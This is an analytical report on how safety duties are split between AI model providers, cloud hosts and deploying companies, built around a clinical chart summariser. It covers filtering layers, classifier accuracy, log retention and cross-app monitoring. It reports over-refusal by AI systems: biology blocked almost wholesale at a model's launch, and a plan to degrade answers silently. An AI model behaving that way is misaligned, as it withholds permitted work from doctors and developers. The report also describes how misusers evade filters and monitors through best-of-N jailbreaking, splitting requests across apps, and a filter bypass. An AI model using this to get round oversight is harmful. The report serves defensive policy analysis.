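# Dividing safety duties between AI model providers and the companies that deploy their models

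## The companies between a model and its users

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". A few companies, called model providers, train these models and offer them to others. Thousands of other companies, called deployers, offer users products or services built on a provider's model. Several companies therefore stand between a model and its users, and each has some chance to prevent harm. Companies and lawmakers disagree about which company should block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and decide who gets access, and about who should be held responsible when one of those jobs isn't done.

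Elation Health, a US company, sells an electronic health record to primary care practices. One feature, Clinical Insights, reads a patient's chart before a visit and writes a short summary. According to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, its inputs include problem lists, medications, visit notes, lab results and vital signs. A doctor clicks a button such as "Summarize last three visits" and gets a paragraph or two, with citations back to the chart. Elation rents the model that writes the summaries. According to *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Elation launched the feature in September 2025 on another provider's model, found it slow (a median of 26 seconds before the first results), and then moved to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A small team connected the new model in three days, and every user had it roughly two weeks later.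 The speed figures come from a vendor's success story and deserve some skepticism, but the case shows that a builder can replace its model provider within a month without doctors or patients having to do anything or even noticing.

Elation's chain is fairly short, running from Anthropic to Elation, the medical practice, the doctor and the patient. Other products have more links. Forcura, which summarises referrals for healthcare providers, runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to a case study by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Bedrock hosts other companies' models, so Amazon is an intermediary that passes Claude on without having trained it or being its end user. A chain can also contain a downstream modifier, a company or research group that changes someone else's model, often by training it further. Meditron, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama adapted for medicine. A clinical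 summariser with all these links would have a model provider, a modifier, a cloud host, an application builder, a hospital that buys the product and a doctor who reads the summary and treats the patient.

### Three duties

Filtering means blocking harmful requests or outputs while the model is in use. In a product like Elation's, a filter might block any summary sentence that lists a drug that isn't in the patient's chart.

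Monitoring means checking usage logs for misuse or failure and acting on the findings. Suppose the builder sees that one doctor's login opened summaries for 400 patients overnight, none of whom has an appointment. Someone has probably stolen the password, so the builder locks the account.

A use restriction limits who may use a model or for what purpose. A contract, a technical control or a law can impose it. For example, a company that builds a tool for summarising medical charts could require in its contract that only licensed clinicians use the tool, and enforce the rule with a check at login.

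These duties require different information. A filter can often work from the request alone. Monitoring requires stored records, since 400 charts in a night look odd only when seen together. Restricting who may use the tool requires knowing who the person is. So who can carry out a duty depends heavily on how the model reaches the deployer.

### Four routes from provider to deployer

The simplest route is the provider's own app, as when a doctor opens Claude or ChatGPT in a browser and pastes in a note. There is no separate application builder. The hospital may have bought the account, or it may not know the doctor is using it.

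Products like Elation's usually rely on an application programming interface, or API. The builder's software sends chart text and instructions to the provider's servers and receives a summary. A cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock works much the same way, except that the model runs on the reseller's machines and the customer's contract is with the reseller. Some providers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a hospital could run the whole system on its own servers.

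The table gives the usual position on each route. Individual contracts vary.

| Route | What the provider sees | What the deployer sees | What the provider can change or switch off | What the deployer can change or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Prompts and the user's account. Purpose only as far as the text reveals it. Outcomes only if the user reports them. | A hospital that buys accounts knows its staff, their work and what happened to the patient. Its view of prompts depends on the plan. | The model, its filters, any feature, any single account. | Who gets an account, and some settings. |
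| Provider's API | Prompts, for as long as the contract allows. The customer company, rarely its individual users. Purpose only from the prompts and what the customer discloses. No outcomes. | Prompts, logins and purpose. Outcomes only if doctors report back. | The model version, its filters, the customer's entire access. | Its own instructions and filters, any user's account, the choice of provider. |
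| Cloud reseller | Usually no prompts, no user identities, no outcomes. The reseller holds whatever records exist. | The same as through the API. | Conditions of access, such as compulsory record-keeping, and whether the reseller may offer the model. | The same as through the API, plus record-keeping settings. Strict settings make some models unavailable. |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, apart from public reports of misuse. | Everything, if it keeps records. | Licence terms and future versions, but no copy that someone has already downloaded. | Everything, including the model's safety training. |

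In every row, information about outcomes is weakest. If a summary leaves out an allergy and the patient has a reaction, the doctor and the patient may find out, and the clinic's records may show it. The builder learns of it only if somebody at the clinic reports the error. The model provider is one step further from the clinic.

The cloud row has been the least stable. Amazon runs each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. InfoQ (2026) noted that Bedrock passed many customers' procurement and legal reviews because of that guarantee. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, and required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform. At launch, Bedrock customers had to let their data leave Amazon's security boundary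 to use Fable 5.

Amazon has since changed the arrangement, and within a few months it replaced Anthropic as the reviewer of suspicious prompts to the same model. Under AWS's *Data retention*, records for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 stay inside Amazon's systems for up to 30 days. Amazon's staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. A customer that does not allow any storage gets an error when it calls either model, unless it has an exemption. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, staff review only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, and Amazon can suspend customers who break the terms or ignore its questions.

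These rules do not apply to most products. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that trigger compulsory storage, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Elation uses for its summaries, is not on the list.

### Who counts as the deployer

In everyday speech, Elation is the deployer because it puts the product in front of users. The EU's AI Act instead calls a company that builds a system on another company's general-purpose model a "downstream provider", and reserves "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system professionally. Under the Act, Elation is therefore a provider and the medical practice is the deployer.

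A company's legal role can also change. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, legally becomes a provider. A hospital that bought a chart summariser and rebuilt it to recommend treatments could therefore take on a provider's legal duties.

Industry documents also define these roles differently. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade group BSA, separates the developer of a model, the integrator that builds it into an application, and the deployer that uses the application for a business task. Under these definitions, Elation is an integrator. A statement that "deployers should monitor use" therefore applies to a software company in one document and a doctor's practice in another, and the two have very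 different means of complying.

### What each side knows

The provider knows how the model was trained, what it can do, and which tricks have defeated its safeguards before. If it can see traffic at all, it sees traffic from many customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each message may look merely odd on its own. If the attacker spreads the attempts over several customers' products, each deployer sees only a handful of odd messages, and only someone who can see traffic across those customers will recognize an attack.

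The deployer knows the people and the setting. A hospice doctor who asks how much morphine would stop an adult's breathing is making an ordinary safety check, but the same question from an anonymous member of the public might be a sign of danger. The provider receives the same words in both cases, but Elation can tell that the login belongs to a prescriber, and the practice knows which patient is in the room.

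Wang and colleagues trace the gap to the way companies now build AI. The developer of an older, single-purpose system, such as a tool for screening tenants, knew its final use and often worked alongside the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model finishes it before most of its uses exist, and many of those uses are hard or impossible to foresee. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that providers should escape responsibility, since providers still control the core of the system, there are only a few of them, and everyone downstream depends on them.

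Outsiders can't easily make up for what the companies fail to tell each other. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored the major developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Use and impact after release were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. A later Partnership on AI review of 13 providers, which Lucy Smith summarised for the news site AIhub, found that knowledge about usage had improved while the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remained unknown. That fits the table, because the provider's or the host's servers record usage, while harm mostly happens in places like the clinic.

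### Two schemes for assigning the work

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, has set out most fully who should do what. It issued advice for model providers in 2023, and its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extended that advice to the groups that adapt models, host them and build applications on them. The guidance assigns each safety measure one or more primary actors and sometimes a secondary actor, who should consider, adapt or support the measure. For instance, model providers are the primary actors for cleaning training data, and adapters are secondary. Filters for a particular use are the responsibility of adapters and application developers.

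Those assignments concern openly released models. For the most advanced models offered only through an API or a host, Partnership on AI asks much more of providers. It asks them to check customers' identity or eligibility, limit the rate of requests, filter content, monitor continuously, and give clear documentation to the companies building on the models.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* sorts 15 measures into preventing, detecting and responding, and assigns them by role. Much of the role-by-role list grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. Model providers and application developers are the primary actors for monitoring, and hosts are secondary. Hosts and application developers are responsible for punishing users who break the rules. The workshop's participants also noted that a company's position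 in the chain is a poor guide to what it can do. For example, a host that runs a model for its customers can monitor use about as well as an application developer can, but a host that only offers the file for download may be unable to.

The list has two gaps that matter for a product like Elation's. It assigns monitoring to two primary actors but doesn't specify which should act first, or what either may assume about the other. The table of assignments also has columns for providers, adapters, hosts and application developers, but none for the organisation that uses the product. The accompanying map of the chain includes medical patients and finance companies as users, with no tasks. The table therefore lists no duties for a hospital, although the hospital is where a bad summary does its damage.

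A group led from the University of California, Berkeley wrote a general rule instead. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to foundation models. Under its rule, an organisation should take on every risk task for which it has "access to information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability sufficient for constructive action", and any task for which its access or capability is substantially greater than that of others in the chain.

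Barrett and colleagues derive tasks for providers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, anticipating and guarding against foreseeable misuse, and passing information downstream. Companies that build and deploy applications should work out the risks of their own setting, ask the provider for information they lack, and report up the chain any serious flaws and near misses that could harm other customers. A company that substantially extends a model, for example by further training, should consider following the provider's guidance as well. In the clinical case, Anthropic would test Claude's knowledge of toxins, and Elation would test whether summaries omit allergies. If Elation traced an omitted allergy to a fault in the model, it would tell Anthropic, because other medical products may share the fault.

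The assignment rule adapts to new products better than a fixed list, and the words "opportunity to develop capability" prevent a company from excusing itself by choosing not to look. But a strict reading of the rule would push Anthropic to collect more prompts so that it could monitor better, and in medicine those prompts are patients' charts. Although Barrett and colleagues treat privacy as a quality that a trustworthy system should have, the rule doesn't balance the downsides of collecting information against the benefits.

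The Berkeley rule also overlooks the fact that companies choose who holds the information. On Bedrock, a change in the storage arrangement moved the records from Anthropic to Amazon, which put Amazon in the best position to monitor. Anthropic is now trying another arrangement for large customers, set out in a September 2026 plan, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse and send alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic would supply the capability and the customer would hold the information, so the Berkeley rule would assign monitoring to both. A large bank has a security team to read the alerts, but a three-doctor practice would have to depend on the company that sold it the software.

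## Filtering harmful requests and outputs

A request to a product built on someone else's model usually passes through several filters, and the company that built the product controls only some of them.

### One request, five layers

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chart assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A doctor asks it what blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, would be toxic for a patient with failing kidneys.

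The deployer's input check screens the question first. The company may have written a rule against questions unrelated to patients, or it may rent a moderation service that scores text for violence, sexual content and similar material. The company can change or remove this check whenever it wants.

Next, the provider's input classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model, scores the text for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, such checks run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. They cover everything the model reads, including attached files, so an old toxicology report in the chart could trigger a block even if the doctor's question is harmless. The deployer can't turn this classifier off and can only choose what happens after a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request moves to a less capable Claude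 model unless the user has turned off automatic switching. A company that uses the API has to set up that fallback itself. Until it does, its software receives a technically successful response with a stop code in place of the answer, and may show the doctor an empty box if the company hasn't planned for this. Once the fallback is in place, the company has to test both models, since some answers will come from the weaker one.

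If the question gets through, the main model may still refuse it, because the provider has trained it to decline certain requests. A deployer can influence this layer with standing instructions (a "system prompt"), for instance by telling the model that its users are doctors. How much that helps depends on the provider. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, then reran 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came more from the provider's servers than from the models. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can also train the model to stop refusing.

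The provider's output classifier then scores the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off midway. The deployer can't disable this layer either. Finally, the deployer can optionally run its own output check, such as comparing every dose in the answer with a drug database.

Any of these layers can block a request, and none can restore one that another layer has blocked. A deployer can therefore make its product stricter than the provider's settings, but it needs the provider's agreement to make the product looser. Mistakes by the provider's filters can also cost the deployer money. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic bills for requests that its biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs) and AI-development classifiers block before any output. It doesn't bill for requests blocked at that stage by its cybersecurity classifiers,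 which have more false alarms.

Customers who use a model through a cloud reseller may also face different filtering from the provider's direct customers. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August 2026, it made the change on its own platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, the digoxin question might have been allowed on one platform and blocked on another, even though both ran the same model.

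### How well provider classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements, mostly from tests of its own systems. For its first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it trained filters on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The filters were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of attacks succeeded against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7% and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

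The second generation uses much less computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to catch. In human testing, this cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, but it used 50% more computing power than the old pair. They reduced the computing power by first screening exchanges with a probe, a simple detector that uses the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the more computationally demanding check, so the probe can err on the side of flagging too much.

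| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Serious vulnerabilities found in testing | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the second-generation system, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most of the forbidden questions. That is a strong result, but the last row of the table is less precise than it looks, since three more finds would have given the new system a slightly worse rate than the old one. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

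The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses activations that the model has already calculated. Only the party running the model has access to those activations, so a deployer that uses the model through an API would have to pay for a separate classifier to screen every exchange.

Those low error rates come from a filter with a narrow target. Claude Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which cover offensive hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. That isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of harmless requests, since a session contains many requests and some of the blocks are correct, but it gives an idea of how much more harmless use a broad filter blocks. SC Media reported that the classifiers blocked every offensive hacking task when the tester made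 no attempt at evasion, and that attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time in long automated tests that allowed retries. More than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Anthropic's classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Three days after launch, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past the hacking filter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. By Anthropic's account, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and every other model it tested,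 including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging.

A provider in that position has good reason to err on the strict side. One borderline miss made the product unavailable to every customer for more than two weeks. When the filter wrongly blocks a programmer's request, the programmer still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

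### Why most flags are wrong

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Take a product that handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

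Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flags are correct, which is under 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, as Anthropic measured for its second-generation system, raises that share only to about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

A flag alone is a poor reason to punish anyone, so the response to it should be mild. If 10,000 innocent people are flagged, sending them to a weaker model is a nuisance, but closing their accounts would be a scandal. Two-stage systems work because the second stage checks far fewer innocent requests. In an earlier version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If that tenth contains nearly all the harmful requests, they are about ten times as common there as in the whole stream, and a given false alarm rate at the second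 stage flags about a tenth as many innocent requests as it would across all traffic.

Suppose a provider's filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and the deployer adds a weaker filter that misses 20%. If the two filters fail independently, together they miss only 1%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a request that gets past one filter is probably unusual or carefully disguised, and the disguise may work on the other filter too. If the deployer's filter misses 60% of the requests that get past the provider's, together they miss 3%. If it misses all of them, the deployer's filter adds false alarms without stopping any more harmful requests.

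Two filters are least likely to be independent when they come from the same vendor, because they probably share training data and definitions of harm. Using two vendors doesn't guarantee independence. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, describes several open safety classifiers that a deployer can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels text as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. Aegis-Guard comes in a "defensive" and a "permissive" version, so the deployer can choose how strict to be. But Aegis-Guard was made by further training Llama Guard, so a company that ran both would have two related filters.

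A second filter helps when it uses a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal probe and an ordinary text classifier caught different things, so the pair was more robust than either alone, although one company had built both. A deployer can probably contribute most by using information the provider lacks, such as the user's job, the patient's chart or the clinic's normal pattern of work. Even a mediocre filter built on such information can be worth having. If it missed 40% of harmful requests, but independently of the provider's filter, 2% would get past both, which is fewer than with the stronger filter whose misses overlap with the provider's.

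*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes large vendors' ready-made services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, as efficient and general-purpose but often opaque and weak on content whose meaning depends on context. These services are easy to add, but they tend to fail on the cases where a deployer's knowledge would help most.

A filter built for one task can block less legitimate work than a general-purpose filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a tool that screens genome-editing plans drafted by AI agents. It refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts its false refusal rate for such plans below about 1% with 95% confidence. The test plans came from fixed templates that varied the gene site, the inserted material and the cell type, so the result doesn't cover the many ways a scientist might phrase a request. It also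 doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the tool catches. Still, a tool that screens only genome editing didn't need to block as broadly as the general-purpose classifiers on Fable 5, which were blocking nearly all biology at launch.

### Harms that depend on the setting

Some answers are harmful in any setting, whoever asks for them, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or sexual images of children. No hospital, school or software company has a product that needs either. Other answers are dangerous in one setting and routine in another. For example, the lethal dose of a drug is basic knowledge for a prescriber. Breaking into a computer network is a crime unless the network's owner has paid for it to be done. A sex scene is fine in a tool for romance novelists but unacceptable in a homework app.

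There is a strong case for providers to filter harms that don't depend on the setting. No deployer needs an exception, so the provider doesn't need to know the context. If 99% of a thousand deployers filter well, a person who wants such material can still get it through one of the other ten, whereas a provider's filter covers all thousand. The provider may also have access to expertise that deployers don't. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the energy department's laboratories, which a company that summarises medical charts could not realistically do. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, which is far from enough on its own. If it made errors at the same rate on harmless conversations, it would wrongly flag 400,000 out of 10 million. Anthropic uses it as one part of a larger system for identifying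 misuse.

When the harm of a request depends on the setting, the deployer usually has the information needed to judge it. For example, the deployer may know that a question about morphine comes from a hospice doctor, have a signed contract showing that a network's owner agreed to a security test, or use an age check to tell adults from children.

Anthropic's division of cybersecurity requests into four groups shows where the boundary falls. Its classifiers are meant to block everything in the "prohibited" group, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water plant, because these tasks help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers penetration testing and writing exploits, which are daily work for security professionals. Anthropic writes that the difference between a legitimate and a harmful request of this type is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". "Low-risk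 dual use" includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools would also find. The "benign" group includes debugging and patching.

By Anthropic's description, the high-risk group depends on facts about the user. Fable 5 still blocks this group, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Fable 5 also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group as part of the safety margin. Because Anthropic can't verify the setting, it treats a harm that depends on the setting as if it were the same everywhere.

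Anyone can open an API account and describe it as a hospital, so a provider that lets deployers control a filter could be handing that control to an attacker. The provider has to know something about its customers first. Anthropic says it is factoring signals about how trustworthy an account is into the narrower filters on Claude Opus 5, and organisations that pass a check can get a version of its strongest model with looser safeguards. For content that is merely unsuitable for some audiences, a lying customer is much less dangerous, and a filter that is on by default and that the deployer can adjust seems enough.

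### Over-refusal and decisions about whole professions

Separating harms that should be blocked everywhere from harms that depend on the setting works only while the first group stays small. This is hard in biology, where makers of live vaccines have to grow dangerous pathogens, which looks like something to block everywhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it no longer trusted that this was enough, and it launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

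That decision mostly hurt students, patients and doctors with ordinary questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Doctors should now get more help with clinical work. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. One company has in effect decided which tool a whole profession may use. A drug company with its own biosafety committee has no say unless it applies to Anthropic for looser filters.

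Anthropic defends the block by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, and that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That's a decent argument for a temporary block, and the August update shows that Anthropic did narrow it. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is blocking the right requests, and refusal counts won't settle it. Weidener and colleagues found that models refused anywhere from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same biology prompts. They also scored how much more often each model refused the riskier prompts than the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, though it was only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than earlier versions but was no better at catching the riskier prompts, and its score fell by 65%.

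Broad filters also hinder independent evaluation. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 at launch because the classifiers refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

Those blocks were visible, but Anthropic at first planned to reduce Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected on behalf of small companies like his own, a travel app with search-ranking models he trains himself. If Claude gave him bad advice on one of those models, he couldn't know whether the problem was hard, the model had made a mistake or a hidden rule had taken effect. Anthropic had estimated that the measure would affect 0.03% of developers, but Ready replied that ordinary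 software companies increasingly do this type of work. Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that visibly fall back to another model. A deployer that knows about a block can reword the request, route it to another provider or tell the doctor to look the answer up, but if it doesn't know that an answer has been degraded, it will ship the bad answer.

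## Monitoring use and sharing what it shows

A filter judges one exchange at a time, so a careful attacker can get past it by splitting a harmful project into questions that each seem harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. A network administrator might ask either question. To notice the pattern, someone has to store the first conversation until the second takes place and recognize that the two are related.

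### From a log to a suspension

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data computed from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic also deletes ordinary API traffic within 30 days, but under its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it can keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. Since most flags are mistaken when misuse is rare, some of those chats probably belong to people who did nothing wrong.

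Cloud hosts keep their own records on different terms. Google Cloud stores only suspicious prompts for most of Google's own models, but everything for the more capable models it hosts for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Route | What the company keeps for safety review | Usual limit | Whose staff may read flagged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, responses, classifier results | 30 days | OpenAI |
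| Anthropic's API, most capable models | Prompts and responses | 30 days, or two years after a flag | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Amazon |
| Most of Google's own models on Google Cloud | Prompts that look suspicious | 90 days | Google |
| Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Google |

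These are default terms, and large customers often get better ones. For example, Google Cloud customers that have signed a master agreement are exempt by default from prompt logging for most of Google's own models.

Microsoft and Anthropic both limit when their staff can read customers' prompts and outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, runs algorithms that look for signs of recurring abuse. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. An AI model usually reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees step in where necessary. Employees need a manager's approval and retrieve records one request at a time. For its most capable models, Anthropic blocks all staff from reading stored conversations by default. A flag can let a small group of approved reviewers read them, and a log that the reviewers can't edit records each access.

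Providers usually take a mild first step after a flag. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs more checks. If a customer's traffic repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. Google may ask the customer for an explanation before it suspends anything. An older version of Microsoft's terms usually gave customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases.

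The law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse images. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer's contract otherwise forbids storage.

Deployers can sometimes identify which of their users are responsible for misuse. Microsoft (2024) introduced a report that scores a deployer's users for abusive behaviour and lists the worst offenders, leaving the deployer's administrators to decide what to do. This works within one application, but someone determined to misuse a model can use several applications.

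### One misuser, fifty apps

One person could split an attack on a company's network into 1,000 harmless-looking requests and send 20 through each of 50 apps built on the same provider's model. Each deployer would see only its own 20. The provider would see all 1,000, but they would arrive under 50 customers' accounts, mixed with everyone else's traffic, with nothing to show that they came from one person.

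Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier raises a weak warning on 5% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. A misuser who sends 20 requests in any one app triggers one warning there on average. But about 18% of ordinary users who send 20 requests also trigger at least one, so the deployer can't sensibly investigate everyone with a warning. Over 1,000 requests, the misuser averages 50 warnings and an ordinary user averages 10. If the warnings are independent, investigating anyone with 30 or more would catch the misuser over 99% of the time and pick out fewer than one in a million ordinary users.

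In practice, warnings aren't independent, because some people have innocent reasons to keep asking about attacks. A professional penetration tester would probably cross the threshold too. Combining the requests would give the provider a good list of people to review, but the provider would still need the deployers' help to tell testers from criminals. US drug wholesalers have a similar blind spot when a pharmacy splits its orders among several suppliers.

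The provider could link the requests if each app sent a stable code for each user, which doesn't have to reveal the user's name. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells deployers to hash a username or email address, using a function that always turns the same input into the same meaningless string. For visitors who haven't logged in, a deployer can send a code for the session. Anthropic's API has an optional field for the same purpose, and Anthropic tells deployers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it. Vercel, whose gateway relays requests from apps to AI models, has its own version.

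OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access over suspicious hacking requests if it sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives deployers a strong reason to send them, especially those with many users, such as a hospital software company with 5,000 doctors. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also asks deployers to link every upload to a user.

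But these codes mostly help to find one bad user inside one app, because each deployer makes its own. One hashes the email address, another hashes an account number and a third makes up random strings, so the misuser looks like 50 unrelated people. OpenAI's identifiers don't even carry over between its own APIs unless the app sends the same value to each. To connect the 1,000 requests, all 50 deployers would have to build the code from the same information in the same way, and the misuser would have to sign up with the same email address everywhere. As long as the codes are optional, the misuser can also choose apps that don't send any.

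A common code would also be worse for privacy. Anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one, look for matches, and follow a person from a medical app to a dating app. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but anyone who held the key could still do it.

Even within one app, the system depends on the deployer's good faith. OpenAI blocks the code rather than the person, and says it currently can't unblock an individual code. If it blocked a toxicologist by mistake, the deployer would be tempted to issue them a new one. A careless deployer might also let a real misuser get a new code by opening a second account. OpenAI asks deployers to prevent this, but it can't easily tell a new user from an old one with a new code.

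### Traffic that the provider can't see

Under some contracts, the provider stores no prompts or responses once it has answered a request, an arrangement called "zero data retention". OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved, and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Its real-time filters keep running, and it adds blocks on individual hacking requests. The provider can therefore still stop a request that is dangerous by itself, but it can't connect a request to earlier ones.

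When a company uses a model through a cloud platform, the model's developer doesn't always receive the prompts. Amazon doesn't pass customers' Claude prompts on to Anthropic, and Microsoft doesn't pass Azure customers' prompts for OpenAI's models on to OpenAI. But according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic does process the prompts for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform, using infrastructure it manages itself, while Microsoft handles identity and billing.

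Anthropic and Google give conflicting accounts of what happens to stored data from Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud. Anthropic's help page says the data stays in Google Cloud, but Google's says customers must allow Google to share it with Anthropic. A hospital's lawyer would need a written answer before the hospital sent any patient charts.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 apps use the provider's API directly, 15 go through Bedrock, 10 go through Google Cloud and 5 run an open-weight model on their own servers. Even if every app identified the misuser by the same code, the provider might see only 400 of the requests, Amazon 300 and Google 200. Only the deployers could see the last 100, if they kept logs. The provider's 400 requests would still produce about 20 warnings, compared with 4 for an ordinary user, which is plenty to act on. Splitting the logs among a few hosts therefore matters less than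 lacking a common identifier. But if the 20 direct customers all had zero-retention contracts, the provider would have no history to search. Amazon would have none either if its customers used an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS stores nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses.

### What providers say they have found

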